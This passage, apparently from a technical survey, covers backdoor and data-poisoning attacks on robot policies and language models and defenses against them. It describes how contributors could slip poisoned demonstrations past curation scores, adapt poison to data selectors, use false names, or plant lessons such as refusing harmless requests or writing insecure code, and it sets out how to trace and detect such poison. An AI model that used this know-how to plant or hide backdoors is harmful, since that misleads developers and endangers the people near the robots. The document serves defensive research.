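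A single poisoned episode left after filtering may not be enough to preserve the whole attack. In the SmolVLA experiment, the arm locked into the planted position with three poisoned episodes but not with one, so it matters how many remain as well as whether any do. If scores are independent, removing 10% of episodes leaves all three poisoned ones in 73% of cases.

Curation can also concentrate the poison. Three episodes out of 323 are 0.9% of the data. If a curator discards two thirds of the dataset and all three survive, they are 2.8% of what is left. Their survival would be bad luck if the score were uninformative, but it is unsurprising if the contributor has found out what the score rewards.

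### Contributors who seek a high score

Outside robotics, researchers have shown that people can manipulate attribution scores. The motive in these studies is usually money, because a developer might pay data providers based on how much their data contributed to the model.

*Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) tested two attacks by a provider in this position, using image classification and text generation tasks. The provider makes small changes to real data before handing it over. One attack inflated the provider's compensation by 185% to 643%, and the other by 200% to 456%. The paper is inconsistent about whether these figures are increases or the new payment as a percentage of the original, so the true increases may be 100 percentage points lower.

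Neither attack requires access to the developer's training data, the model's internals, or the scores. The first requires only query access to an earlier version of the model, and exploits the fact that outliers tend to score as influential. For the second, the attacker must know what kind of data the developer uses and how training works. Both attacks assume that the developer collects data in rounds and that most of it stays the same from one round to the next. Robot datasets that grow by regular contributions could meet these conditions.

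Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, considered instead a dishonest trainer who leaves the data unchanged but produces a slightly different model that gives chosen examples a high influence rank. This worked for up to 94% of the chosen examples on one image dataset, with a 5.4-point loss of accuracy. When the loss was limited to 3 points, the success rate for moving an example to the top rank was 64% to 88% across three datasets. The models were simple classifiers on top of fixed image features. Yadav and colleagues also proved that some examples can't be manipulated this way, whatever the model. A contributor of demonstrations couldn't carry out this attack alone, but a company that both trains and scores policies for its clients could.

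Follow-up work has lowered the requirements for such attacks. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025) studies sellers who change only their own data, without colluding or knowing the exact valuation algorithm. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) finds that a participant in distributed training can manipulate attribution without harming the shared model's overall usefulness, so the manipulation may not cause a detectable drop in performance.

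Someone could also hide poison by registering under several names and uploading only one or two bad demonstrations from each account. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) studies false names in a different setting, payments based on the Shapley value, which credits each participant with its average contribution across all the orders in which participants could join. It proves that no payment rule can be exactly fair in this sense and also immune to a provider who registers under several names.

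A contributor who wants money has to raise the score of their records, while one who wants to plant a backdoor must also make sure that the harmful lesson survives the changes made to raise the score. *Characterizing and Defending Utility-Hijacking in Instruction-Tuning Data Selection* (Ren, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested this combination on language models. The model's owner scores a pool of records and trains only on the best, typically the top 15%. A malicious supplier contributes about a tenth of the pool and adapts its records to the selector. The supplier needs an exact or close copy of the selector, but can't see the owner's clean data or find out which records the owner selected.

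They measured enrichment, the share of poison in the selected data divided by its share in the original pool. A value of 1 means that selection neither filters nor concentrates the poison. The results varied widely:

| Selector | Lesson planted | Enrichment before adaptation | Enrichment after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LESS (influence-based) | Refusing harmless requests | 1.85 | 5.18 |
| IFD (difficulty) | Refusing harmless requests | 1.21 | 6.07 |
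| DEITA (quality) | Refusing harmless requests | 0.27 | 0.93 |
| DEITA (quality) | Writing insecure code | – | 6.67 |
| IFD (difficulty) | Writing insecure code | – | 0 |

LESS is the method most similar to the robot scores, since it selects records by their estimated influence. It concentrated the poison even before the supplier adapted to it. After adaptation, a model trained on its selection refused 19% of requests, compared with 1% for a model trained on a random selection of the same size. DEITA's enrichment of insecure-code records reached 6.67, the maximum for a 15% selection (1/0.15), so it must have selected every such record. Yet it slightly filtered out the refusal records, while IFD did the reverse. A selector's resistance to one kind of poison therefore did not predict its resistance to another.

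Based on these differences, Ren and colleagues tried a defense in which two dissimilar selectors ranked the whole pool. They gave each record the worse of its two ranks and kept the records that ranked best. Enrichment of the insecure-code records fell from 6.67 to 0, and enrichment of false facts, a third kind of poison, fell from 3.59 to 0.67. The defense also worked when the supplier knew the combined rule and chose among prepared records to get past it, but nobody has tested it against a supplier who writes new records for that purpose.

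Combining two robot scores would help only if at least one can detect the poison. In the two-parameter example, CUPID run without the trigger and a dot product with a trusted set that lacks the trigger would each give the poisoned and clean demonstrations the same score, so combining them would not help. Pairing CUPID with a normalized score or a check for contradictory instructions would be more promising.

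No one seems to have tried to inflate a robot demonstration's score. An attacker would find CUPID harder to imitate than a language-model selector, because its scores depend on rollouts of the buyer's policy on the buyer's robot. But shared tasks and open models such as SmolVLA would make an approximate copy feasible, and Ren and colleagues found that poison adapted using an 8-billion-parameter model still worked against a 32-billion-parameter one. A backdoor attacker may not even need a high score, because if the curator discards only the worst tenth, a poisoned demonstration that scores like an average clean one stays in the dataset.

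## Tracing a triggered failure back to the demonstrations that caused it

Attribution is much more promising after someone has seen the robot misbehave, because the bad action can serve as the test quantity. In the two-parameter example, the poisoned demonstration's influence stood out only when the test included the trigger.

### From a bad action to a list of suspects

Suppose a robot that normally shelves mugs has swept one onto the floor, and its log shows a red sticker on the table. An investigator could proceed as follows:

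1. Choose a test quantity f that measures the bad behavior, such as the probability that the policy assigns to the sweeping motion in the logged scene.
2. Compute every demonstration's influence on f and put those that most encourage the sweep at the top of the list.
3. Watch the recordings at the top and look for something they share, such as an object, a word or a contributor.
4. Remove the suspects and retrain.
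5. Run the new policy with and without the sticker. If it still sweeps, compute the ranking again and remove more.

Step 5 also determines how many demonstrations to remove, which a curator without an incident has to guess. But one normal run with the sticker is weak evidence that the backdoor is gone. If the backdoor still works in 10% of triggered runs, it takes 29 triggered runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The procedure also removes only the behavior that somebody observed, so a second backdoor with a different trigger could remain.

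### Why the culprits can rank low

Plain influence scores often fail at step 2, even with the right test. Hammoudeh and Lowd showed this in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (2022), on a task that should have been easy. They trained image classifiers on 10,000 photographs of frogs and airplanes, plus 150 handwritten zeros labeled as airplanes. The classifiers labeled every new zero as an airplane. Classifiers trained on the photographs alone split the zeros almost evenly between the two classes, so the planted images must have been responsible. Yet none of the four influence methods tested consistently ranked planted images among the five most influential, and influence functions ranked frog photographs highest.

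The loss gradient explains why. If a is the model's output, the chain rule gives

∇ℓ = (∂ℓ/∂a) · ∇a

For a squared error, the first factor is the error that remains after training. Once the model has learned an example well, this error is tiny, so the gradient and the influence score are tiny too. Networks learn simple, distinctive patterns quickly, and triggers are usually simple and distinctive. In this experiment, the median loss was often several orders of magnitude lower on the planted images than on the photographs.

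A second reason is that poisoned examples produce their effect together, as they did in the two-parameter example. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (Karthikeyan and Søgaard, 2021) illustrates the problem with a classifier whose decision boundary barely moves when one of two neighboring examples is removed, but changes completely when both are. A more accurate influence estimate would not help, because each example really does have little effect on its own.

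The scores also depend on chance. When Karthikeyan and Søgaard trained small image classifiers from different random starting weights, the influence-function scores from one training run had almost no correlation with those from another (rank correlation below 0.02 on both datasets). TracIn scores, summed over checkpoints, were much more stable, with rank correlations of 0.83 and 0.94. Averaging over several states of the model improved detection of poisoned examples, which suggests that an investigator should score more than one trained policy.

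### Comparing directions instead of sizes

Hammoudeh and Lowd correct for small gradients by dividing each gradient by its length, which they call renormalization. The version that did best in the frog and airplane test is a modified TracIn called GAS:

GAS(z) = Σ η cos(∇ℓ(z; θ), ∇ℓ(z′; θ))

The sum runs over checkpoints θ saved during training, η is the learning rate at each checkpoint, z is a training example, and z′ is the observed failure, with the model's wrong output as its label. A training example with a tiny gradient can now score as high as one with a large gradient, if both gradients point in the same direction as the failure's. Using several checkpoints helps because some come from early in training, before the model had learned the poison.

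In the frog and airplane test, renormalization increased the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) by a factor of up to 25. AUPRC is 1 for a perfect ranking and roughly the fraction of examples that are poisoned for a random one, so it is stricter than AUROC when poisoned examples are rare.

They then tested four published attacks, in which poison made up between 0.07% and 1.5% of the data. One used a burst of white noise to make a speech recognizer mistake each digit for the next. The others planted a visual backdoor, poisoned the training sentences of a sentiment classifier, and altered correctly labeled images to change the prediction for one chosen photograph. Starting from a single affected example, GAS and a variant that separately normalizes each network layer ranked the poison almost perfectly for the speech and text attacks and found most of it for the two image attacks.

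RoboDrop already uses a score much like GAS, since it averages cosine similarities over training. An investigator could replace its trusted steps with the steps of the failed run and look at the highest scores instead of the lowest. CUPID may avoid part of the problem on diffusion policies because it scores a demonstrated action by the size of the network's noise prediction, which doesn't shrink to zero as the policy learns the action.

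### Looking for influence that collapses

In *Δ-Influence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) also start from one affected test example, but they measure how each training example's influence changes when they alter the test example. They give the image a random label, then blur, rotate or recolor it, and recompute the influences. This breaks the link between the trigger and the wrong label, so the influence of poisoned examples falls consistently, while that of clean examples may rise or fall depending on the alteration. The method flags a training example if its influence drops by more than a threshold for nearly all the alterations.

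They compared this with simply thresholding EK-FAC scores, a standard approximation of influence functions for neural networks. Each dataset had 50,000 training images, of which 0.25% to 1% were poisoned.

| Dataset and attack | Poison found, EK-FAC | Poison found, Δ-Influence | Share of flagged images that were poisoned, EK-FAC | Share of flagged images that were poisoned, Δ-Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
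| CIFAR-10, invisible pattern | 100% | 100% | 2.9% | 13.3% |
| CIFAR-10, clean-label | 17.4% | 19.4% | 0.8% | 3.3% |
| CIFAR-10, corner patch | 67.1% | 99.1% | 2.8% | 17.6% |
| CIFAR-100, invisible pattern | 96.8% | 100% | 0.9% | 2.9% |
| CIFAR-100, clean-label | 47.2% | 62.4% | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| CIFAR-100, corner patch | 70.0% | 96.9% | 3.2% | 37.3% |

The attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in all six cases after retraining without the images that Δ-Influence flagged. The best competing methods achieved this in three cases.

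Most of the flagged images were clean, however. The method flagged about 4,300 images in CIFAR-100 to find the 125 poisoned with the invisible pattern. Losing 8% of the clean images did little harm there, but a similar loss might do more harm on a robot task like Square, where removing almost any demonstration can lower success. Li and colleagues also tuned the thresholds on a validation set, which somebody investigating a first incident couldn't do without known poisoned examples.

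In the clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, the method found only 19.4% of the poisoned images, yet removing everything it flagged stopped the attack completely. Removing only the other 80.6% had no effect. Li and colleagues conclude that a few images were responsible for the whole attack. This is plausible, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because the flagged set also contained about 2,800 clean images and the other set contained none.

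Tracing from more than one incident helps. On a third dataset, starting from five affected images instead of one raised the share of flagged images that were poisoned from 49.0% to 66.7% for the corner patch, but only from 25.8% to 27.5% for the invisible pattern.

### Retraining on random subsets

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, planted a red square in 20 of about 50,000 training images. They ranked the training images by their influence on 20 triggered test images, and only 2 of the 20 poisoned images were among the 190 most influential. When they retrained without individual images, removing a poisoned image often changed the result hardly more than removing a clean one, so errors in the influence estimates don't fully explain the poor ranking.

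They instead train many models on random subsets of the data. Let U(S) be the score that a model trained on subset S gives to the wrong label. The average marginal effect of an example z is

AME(z) = average of U(S + z) − U(S)

over random subsets S of different sizes that don't contain z. Suppose an attack works if at least two of three poisoned demonstrations are in the training data. Removing one leaves two, so the leave-one-out effect of each is zero. In a random half of the data, though, adding one of them makes the difference whenever exactly one of the other two is present. This happens half of the time, so each has an AME of 0.5.

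A sparse regression estimates all the effects together, assuming that only a few examples matter. In the test with 20 poisoned images, 95.3% of the images it selected were poisoned, and it found 58.8% of the poisoned images. This required training about 2,500 models. In another test with three different triggers, it usually picked out the right group of poisoned images for each failure, whereas a clustering method put nearly all the poisoned images into one group.

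DataMIL's datamodels use a similar idea. Under Lin and colleagues' formula for the number of models, finding three poisoned episodes among 323 would take 200 to 1,200 policies, depending on how noisy the results are. Dass and colleagues trained 10,000 small policies in under three days of GPU time, so this seems feasible for small policies. The investigator could run each policy on the logged observations and check whether it predicts the bad action, without having it control a robot. Retraining a large VLA this many times would take far too much compute, and a small policy might not learn the same backdoor from the same data.

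Grouping the data by source reduces the number of models needed to trace a failure. Lin and colleagues divided 307,159 book reviewers into 308 groups and poisoned the reviews of 15 reviewers in two of them. They used about 1,600 models, first to identify the suspicious groups and then to search for reviewers inside them. They found 60% of the poisoned reviewers with almost no false alarms, while searching all the reviewers directly with the same number of models found none. A robot dataset could similarly be grouped by contributor, although an attacker who uploads under several names would make each group's effect smaller.

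### Where results on language models stand

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two models with about 7 billion parameters on data with one, three or five triggers. For each triggered output, they checked whether the top-ranked training example contained the same trigger. They compared three gradient-based influence methods with representation similarity, a simpler score that measures how closely the model's internal activations on a training example match those on the test example.

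| Triggers | Best influence method, Llama 2 | Representation similarity, Llama 2 | Best influence method, Mistral | Representation similarity, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.0% | 100% | 82.0% | 100% |
| 3 | 52.0% | 100% | 39.0% | 100% |
| 5 | 42.6% | 100% | 20.0% | 95.7% |

Influence functions worked fairly well with one trigger but much worse with several. Some decline is natural, since the top-ranked example then has to match one particular trigger, but representation similarity hardly declined on the same task.

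Influence methods also did worse when harmful examples were rare. They traced a harmful output from Llama 2 to a harmful example more than 92% of the time when half of the fine-tuning data consisted of harmful answers, but at most 7.3% of the time when the harmful share fell to 8%. Representation similarity succeeded 97.7% of the time at that lower share, but it still missed many of the other harmful examples. The data contained 20 harmful examples, and the method's top 20 results included only about half of them for Llama 2 and 16.1% for Mistral.

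Li and colleagues blame the approximation of the inverse Hessian, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged, and, more basically, the fact that a change in the parameters need not produce a corresponding change in behavior.

Their next method, RepT, introduced in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), improved the results further. It joins two vectors to represent each example. One is the activation at the end of the prompt, which represents the situation. The other is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation at the start of the response, which represents how the activation would have to change to produce that response. The score is the cosine similarity between the joined vectors for the training example and the observed failure.

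On backdoor data, RepT had an AUPRC of about 1.0 for all three models tested, while LESS, the best method based on parameter gradients, reached 0.113. LESS already normalizes its gradients, so renormalization alone is probably not enough for large language models. The main comparison doesn't include plain representation similarity, so it is unclear how much the gradient contributes to RepT's result. The datasets contained at least 250 poisoned examples, far more than the three episodes in the SmolVLA attack.

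Work on the problem continues, most recently in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), which concerns tracing safety degradation back to training data.

Representation similarity would take little compute for robots. An investigator could run the logged scene and every demonstration through the policy and compare the activations. But an honest demonstration might also contain a red sticker, and a ranking based only on similarity to the scene would place it near the top. A method like RepT could do better because the actions differ. The honest operator put the mug on the shelf, while in the poisoned demonstration the mug was swept onto the floor. Robot images from the same table also look much more alike than unrelated text prompts do, so the near-perfect results on language models may not carry over.

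### Searching without an observed failure

Sun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *A General Framework for Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Influence Graph*, tried to find poisoned training examples before anyone sees the backdoor triggered. They assume that poisoned examples influence one another more than clean examples do, because the poisoned ones all teach the same narrow association. They link every pair of training examples and weight each link by the average of the two examples' influence on each other. They then look for the group of a given size whose links have the highest average weight. Finding the best group exactly is infeasible for large datasets, so one version starts with the pair that has the highest weight and repeatedly adds the example that keeps the average highest.

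The user has to supply the number of poisoned examples or tune it on other data. Without a fixed number, the method would always select the strongest pair, since adding examples can only lower the average.

Computing the influence for every pair would be feasible for a small robot dataset, because 323 episodes form only about 52,000 pairs. Whether the assumption would hold is less clear. In the two-parameter example, the two poisoned demonstrations have an influence of 12.8 on each other, while two clean ones have an influence of 0.0004. In this respect, the method suits a handful of poisoned episodes better than a large attack. If there were ten poisoned demonstrations instead of two, their influence on one another would fall to 0.17, because each matters less when the others teach the same thing.

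But clean demonstrations can also form small groups. Suppose two of them show an upside-down mug, which requires a different motion. If the upside-down mug changes the correct action by as much as the trigger does, and has its own input and parameter, the two demonstrations influence each other by exactly 12.8. A search for groups of two couldn't distinguish them from the attack. Robot datasets contain many groups like this, since operators often record several nearly identical runs in a row. The method could still produce a shortlist of demonstrations for a person to watch.

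Li and colleagues provide another reason for doubt. They tried starting Δ-Influence from a poisoned training image instead of a failed test image. This found 84.0% of the poison and stopped the attack on CIFAR-100, but on CIFAR-10 it found only 8.4% and the attack still succeeded every time. They argue that poisoned examples affect one another less than they jointly affect the failure. An influence graph might be more reliable because it uses every pair instead of one starting point, but it also depends on poisoned examples affecting one another.

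### Using CUPID's formula on an incident

An investigator can turn CUPID into a tracing method with little change. They collect rollouts that contain the suspected trigger, give each failure a return of −1, and compute the scores as usual. The lowest-scoring demonstrations are the ones that most support the actions in the failed runs. This is an inference from the formula, and no published work appears to have tested it on a backdoor.

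If every rollout fails, as in the TuckBox experiment, the scores are not derivatives of the expected return. They measure how much each demonstration supports the recorded actions, which is what the investigator wants to know. However, these scores can fail for a policy that predicts a single action or a bell curve around one. The gradient of log π(a′|s′) is then proportional to the difference between the action the robot took and the action the policy predicted. If the robot took the predicted action, the difference is zero, and every demonstration scores zero. CUPID's substitute for log π(a′|s′) in diffusion policies avoids this exact cancellation.

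For other policies, the investigator could borrow an idea from Δ-Influence and compare the scene with and without the trigger. Let f be the squared distance between the action the policy predicts with the sticker on the table and the action it predicts in the same scene without it. A demonstration with a positive influence on f widens the gap. In the two-parameter example, clean demonstrations score exactly zero because they affect both predictions equally.

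The attribution score should use only the steps around the bad action. If a sweep takes up 20 steps of a 200-step run, the other 90% is normal behavior, and a score based on the whole run would mostly reflect the demonstrations that taught the robot to reach for mugs. Averaging over all the steps in a demonstration dilutes the score in the same way, so it may be better to rank demonstrations by their few highest-scoring steps. This matters even more for clean-label poison like that of Kalra and colleagues, which can affect single images scattered across the dataset.

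Tracing also depends on what the operator has kept:

- **A reproducible incident.** The robot should fail much more often with the suspected trigger than without it. The comparison should include an unpoisoned policy if one exists, since an unfamiliar word nearly halved the success of clean SmolVLA.
- **The policy's inputs and outputs.** The log has to contain the camera images, joint positions, instruction and commanded actions. A bystander's video can show that the arm swept the mug away, but it doesn't reproduce what the policy received.
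- **The exact policy and its training data.** GAS also needs checkpoints from training. For a fine-tuned VLA, the relevant data may include the original model's training set, which the operator might not have.

An operator can do most of the computation in advance, because the demonstrations' gradients don't depend on the incident. Once those gradients are stored, tracing a 20-step sweep requires only 20 new gradients for each saved version of the policy. A detector that monitors the robot while it runs could identify the incident to trace.

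### When the incident points to the wrong data

A trace identifies the demonstrations that taught a behavior, regardless of what the contributor intended. In TuckBox, it would lead to demonstrations in which competent operators slid a bin that the robot should have lifted. It might be right to remove those demonstrations, but it would be wrong to accuse the operators of sabotage.

The investigator can also pick the wrong trigger. If a red sticker and a new tablecloth were both in the scene, demonstrations with either could rank highly. Rerunning the scene with only one of them present would show which one triggered the failure. The policy's commands may also have been correct, with a mechanical fault causing the failure. Comparing the commands with the arm's movement would check for this.

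A ranking always has a top, even when no demonstration caused the failure. This can happen if somebody fooled the policy with a specially designed image at run time, or if the backdoor was already in a model that the operator downloaded. Hammoudeh and Lowd offer a partial check. They found that the target of an attack usually has an unusual number of highly influential training examples, while an ordinary prediction has many weak influences and few strong ones. They convert each influence v into an anomaly score,

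(v − median)/Q

where Q is a measure of spread that a few extreme values can't distort. They then look at the κ-th highest score and compare it across test cases. For an attack with three poisoned episodes, κ should be at most 3, because attacks with fewer than κ examples are much harder to detect. An honest behavior that the policy learned from three unusual demonstrations could produce the same pattern, so a person still has to watch them.

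An attacker could stage an incident to get good data removed, for example by making the robot fail in a scene that closely resembles a rival's demonstrations and then reporting the failure. Hammoudeh and Lowd consider a related attack, in which planted training examples cause too much data to be removed. They suggest limiting how much data can be removed before a person has to investigate.

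## Screening a contributed dataset in practice

Suppose a team wants to fine-tune a VLA on 10,000 episodes that strangers uploaded. The team can check the recordings, score them, test the trained policy and trace any incident back to the data. Nobody appears to have tried this whole sequence on a poisoned robot dataset, so parts of the table are inferred from how published attacks work.

| Step | What it can establish | What can get past it |
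|---|---|---|
| Consistency checks and replay | The commands produced the recorded motion, and the instruction describes it | Harmful behavior that an operator really performed and labeled correctly |
| Trusted set | How the task looks when nobody has tampered with it | Anything in scenes the set doesn't cover |
| Curation score | Which episodes conflict with the trusted set or hurt tested behavior | A backdoor whose trigger is absent from both |
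| Grouping by contributor | Whether weak suspicions pile up on one source | One bad episode per account |
| Rollouts with varied objects, wording and starting poses | Whether a particular cue sets off misbehavior | Any cue that nobody tried |
| Tracing after an incident | Which episodes taught the observed behavior | Other backdoors that are still dormant |

### Checking the recordings

The easiest check to run compares each commanded joint position with where the arm went next. In an unaltered recording, the arm follows its commands after a short lag. This check would catch the frozen SmolVLA episodes and could catch the relabeled episodes in Guo and colleagues' starting-pose attack.

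The team can also replay the commands in simulation and see whether the object ends up where the video shows it. Replay on a real robot is riskier because the episode may be designed to cause damage. Even an honest episode can fail on replay if the object is a centimeter from its original position.

Other checks need only a script that counts rare words in the instructions, clusters the starting poses, and searches the images for patches of identical pixels. But an episode can pass every check and still be harmful. For example, an operator told to "clear the table" could sweep a mug onto the floor while a red sticker is in view, and the recording would still be internally consistent.

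How much a human reviewer helps depends on what the attacker changed. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) asked 48 professional annotators to find the poison in sets of 1,000 small images, 10% of them poisoned. The annotators missed about 8% of the images with only a wrong label and 11% of those with both a wrong label and an altered picture. When the label was right and only the picture was altered (clean-label poison), they missed over 86%, barely better than guessing. They wrongly flagged 9% of the clean images. Robot video gives a reviewer more information than a small image, but clean-label poison would probably be hard to see there too.

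### Where the trusted set comes from

The safest trusted set is one that the team's operators record on the team's own robot and store where contributors can't edit it. This is practical because QoQ and RoboDrop needed only two to ten trusted demonstrations per task in most of their tests.

A trusted set taken from the contributed data may itself contain poisoned episodes. If 10 of the 10,000 episodes are poisoned, a random draw of 10 has about a 1% chance of including at least one of them, and a random draw of 100 has about a 10% chance. The risk could be higher if the curator picks the episodes that look best, because an attacker can make poisoned episodes look especially good.

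Zeng and colleagues measured the damage from a contaminated trusted set for five image defenses:

| Defense | Poison in trusted set | Measure | Clean trusted set | Contaminated trusted set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | 1 of 100 | Share of poison found | 99.95% | 3.11% |
| MNTD | 10 of 1,000 | AUROC for spotting backdoored models | 0.999 | 0.628 |
| Neural Cleanse | 30 of 1,000 | Attack success after repair | 18.8% | 62.7% |
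| I-BAU | 8 of 1,000 | Attack success after repair | 12.6% | 81.8% |
| MW-Net | 20 of 100 | Model accuracy | 91.2% | 81.8% |

They summarize this as a dramatic decline when less than 1% of the trusted set is poisoned, but only I-BAU's trusted set had so little poison. MW-Net lost nine points of accuracy when 20% of its trusted set was mislabeled. A defense's sensitivity to bad examples in the trusted set depends on how it uses that set.

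The same is true of gradient similarity. In the two-parameter example, if one of the ten trusted demonstrations is a copy of a poisoned demonstration, the QoQ score of the poisoned demonstrations rises from 0 to 1, the same score as clean ones. If the score averaged over the trusted steps instead of taking the best match, a poisoned demonstration would score 0.05 and a clean one 0.90.

### Sifting a clean subset out of poisoned data

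A team that can't record its own trusted set, for example because it doesn't have the contributors' robot, has to find a clean subset in the data it was given. Outlier scores such as self-influence are a poor tool for this. Zeng and colleagues used self-influence to pick 1,000 supposedly clean images under twelve attacks, and in seven cases the selection contained more poisoned images than a random one would.

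Their own method, Meta-Sift, looks for the split of the dataset that makes a model trained on one part do as badly as possible on the other. The idea is that a model trained on clean data will predict poisoned examples badly:

1. Train a model briefly on everything.
2. Give each example a weight between 0 and 1, computed from its loss by a small second network.
3. Adjust that network so that a model trained on the heavily weighted examples has a high loss on the lightly weighted ones.
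4. Repeat with different random seeds to get several models, and have each one weigh a randomly cropped, rotated or blurred copy of every image.
5. Average the weights and keep the top examples of each class.

The 1,000 images that Meta-Sift selected from CIFAR-10 contained no poison under any of the twelve attacks. Meta-Sift took about 500 seconds of computation, compared with 25,000 for self-influence. With its selection as the trusted set, the frequency detector found 88.5% of the poison from one standard attack, compared with 89.3% for a truly clean set and 44.9% for a random one. Purity falls as the selection grows, and it falls sooner under attacks that leave the labels correct. For one such attack on a dataset of traffic signs, the selection stayed almost pure up to about 5% of the data.

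This approach could catch a backdoor that ordinary test runs miss, because it tests the model on the poisoned examples. In the two-parameter example, a policy trained only on the clean demonstrations would miss each poisoned action by about 2 and each clean one by 0.01. But such a policy would also do badly on an honest demonstration with an upside-down mug, so the sifted set would contain mostly ordinary episodes. That is acceptable because a trusted set doesn't need to include every good demonstration. Clean-label poison is harder to detect this way, because its actions are correct and a clean policy may predict them well.

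Later work on images takes a similar approach. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) separates a clean subset from a poisoned training set, for use by defenses that need clean data, typically about 5% of the training set. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) picks a few highly credible examples from each class and expands them into a larger set, assuming that poison is a minority within each class. For robots, the natural equivalent of a class is a task, and the assumption would fail for a rare task if an attacker supplied most of its demonstrations, which could happen.

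### Most flagged episodes are clean

Suppose that 10 of the 10,000 episodes are poisoned, and that the team has a detector that finds 90% of poisoned episodes and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. No robot curation score has shown anything this good against a backdoor. The detector flags 9 poisoned episodes and about 500 of the 9,990 clean ones:

9/(9 + 499.5) = 1.8%

The detector therefore flags about 509 episodes, 98% of which are clean, and leaves one poisoned episode in the dataset. For half of the flagged episodes to be poisoned, it could wrongly flag only 9 clean ones, a false-alarm rate of 0.09%.

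Reviewers can still use the flags to choose which episodes to watch. At three minutes per episode, watching the 509 flagged episodes takes about 25 hours, while watching all 10,000 takes 500. If the reviewers did as well as Zeng and colleagues' annotators did on altered images with wrong labels, they would confirm 8 of the 9 poisoned episodes and also reject about 46 clean ones. But if they did as badly as the annotators did on poisoned images with correct labels, they would confirm only one of the 9.

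### Grouping by contributor

Suppose the 10,000 episodes come from 100 contributors with 100 episodes each, and one of them uploaded all ten poisoned episodes. The detector flags about 5 episodes from each honest contributor and 13 or 14 from the attacker. If false alarms are independent, the attacker has a 97% chance of getting ten or more flags, and about three honest contributors also get that many. Reviewing all 400 episodes from these four contributors takes less time than reviewing the 509 flagged episodes, and it includes the poisoned episode that the detector missed.

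However, false alarms are rarely independent. An honest contributor with an unusual camera angle or grip can collect dozens of flags, so a high count is a reason to inspect the account but doesn't prove an attack. If the attacker spreads the ten poisoned episodes over ten accounts, each account has 5.9 expected flags instead of 5, a difference too small to notice. Grouping by robot, recording site or upload time might link these accounts if the attacker was careless.

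### Unusual demonstrations are worth keeping

Deleting all the flagged episodes would remove 5% of the clean data, and the harm depends on which episodes those are. Suppose 400 clean episodes show the only method that works when the bin is heavy. A detector that flags rare behavior could flag all of them plus 100 other clean episodes. Its false-alarm rate would still be 5%, but the policy would have no clean examples of that method left to learn from. DemInf did something similar in the TuckBox task.

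The team can train one policy with the suspicious episodes and one without. If the policy trained with them does better on the tasks they cover, the episodes contain something useful. This comparison can't rule out a backdoor. When a strategy is valuable but its source is doubtful, it is probably best to have trusted operators record it again. TuckBox had only 40 demonstrations of the better strategy, so re-recording may not take much work.

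### Trying possible triggers on the trained policy

The team can't test a policy with every object and word, but a poisoned dataset normally contains the trigger, so the team can draw candidate triggers from the data: words that occur in only a few instructions, objects that appear in only a few scenes, and small clusters of starting poses. For each candidate, the team runs the policy in the same scene with and without it.

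If the backdoor fires in 90% of triggered runs, two runs per candidate trigger leave a 1% chance of missing it, so 50 candidates take 100 runs. BackdoorVLA completed the attacker's task in half of triggered runs on a real arm. At that rate, five runs per candidate leave a 3% chance of missing it. When testing combinations of a word and an object, only pairs that occur together in some episode need a test, out of 2,500 possible pairs for 50 words and 50 objects.

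A policy failing when a suspected cue is present is only weak evidence of a backdoor, because an odd word also hurt the performance of a clean SmolVLA policy. Evidence is stronger if the policy makes the same unexplained movement each time the cue is present. An ordinary trigger word such as "carefully" might never be included in the list of suspected cues, since honest contributors use it too.

### Watching for the trigger at run time

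Some defenses wait for the trigger to appear instead of ranking the training data. *TMT*, from October 2026, learns what a policy's internal activity looks like in runs without a trigger. One component checks whether the encoded inputs look normal. The other predicts how the activity will change from one network layer to the next and raises an alarm if the prediction is far off.

In the main test, both components learned from normal runs of three LIBERO tasks and then monitored a backdoored OpenVLA-OFT policy on other tasks. The comparison included *TrustVLA*, a defense from July 2026.

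| Attack | Trigger and effect | TMT, detected / false alarms | TrustVLA, detected / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | White patch; task fails | 100% / 0.57% | 100% / 0.57% |
| GoBA | Box; robot pursues the attacker's goal | 83.4% / 8.57% | 18.0% / 50.9% |
| DropVLA | "Carefully" plus a red dot; gripper opens | 73.6% / 0% | 0.4% / 0.4% |

GoBA is harder to detect than BadVLA, probably because the robot moves competently toward the wrong goal. A false-alarm rate of 8.57% would stop a robot about 86 times in 1,000 normal runs.

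The figures for unfamiliar tasks depend on TMT having already flagged a triggered run on a familiar task, because it uses that run to choose which layer to monitor. Without such a run, the team may have only the input-checking component, which on its own caught 15.2% of DropVLA runs on unfamiliar tasks. In a real-robot test with π₀.₅ and GoBA, TMT detected every triggered run without a false alarm, but so did a generic novelty detector using only the robot's state.

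TrustVLA monitors how certain the model is about each part of the image, layer by layer. When the pattern looks abnormal, TrustVLA covers small regions until the pattern returns to normal, then fills in the responsible region from its surroundings. In its own tests, it detected 1,989 of 2,000 triggered runs for BadVLA and all 2,000 for INFUSE, with no false alarms in 2,000 normal runs for each. The tests did not include GoBA or DropVLA, so these results don't contradict the table.

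Repair was less reliable than detection. On LIBERO's long tasks, the BadVLA policy with TrustVLA succeeded in 84.0% of triggered runs, compared with 92.8% of normal ones. On a real arm, the trigger reduced success to 1 in 30 runs on each of two tasks, and TrustVLA raised it to 15 and 24 in 30, compared with 17 and 28 without a trigger. The method needs clean runs for calibration and only handles triggers in a small part of the image, so it does not cover triggers such as a word or a starting pose.

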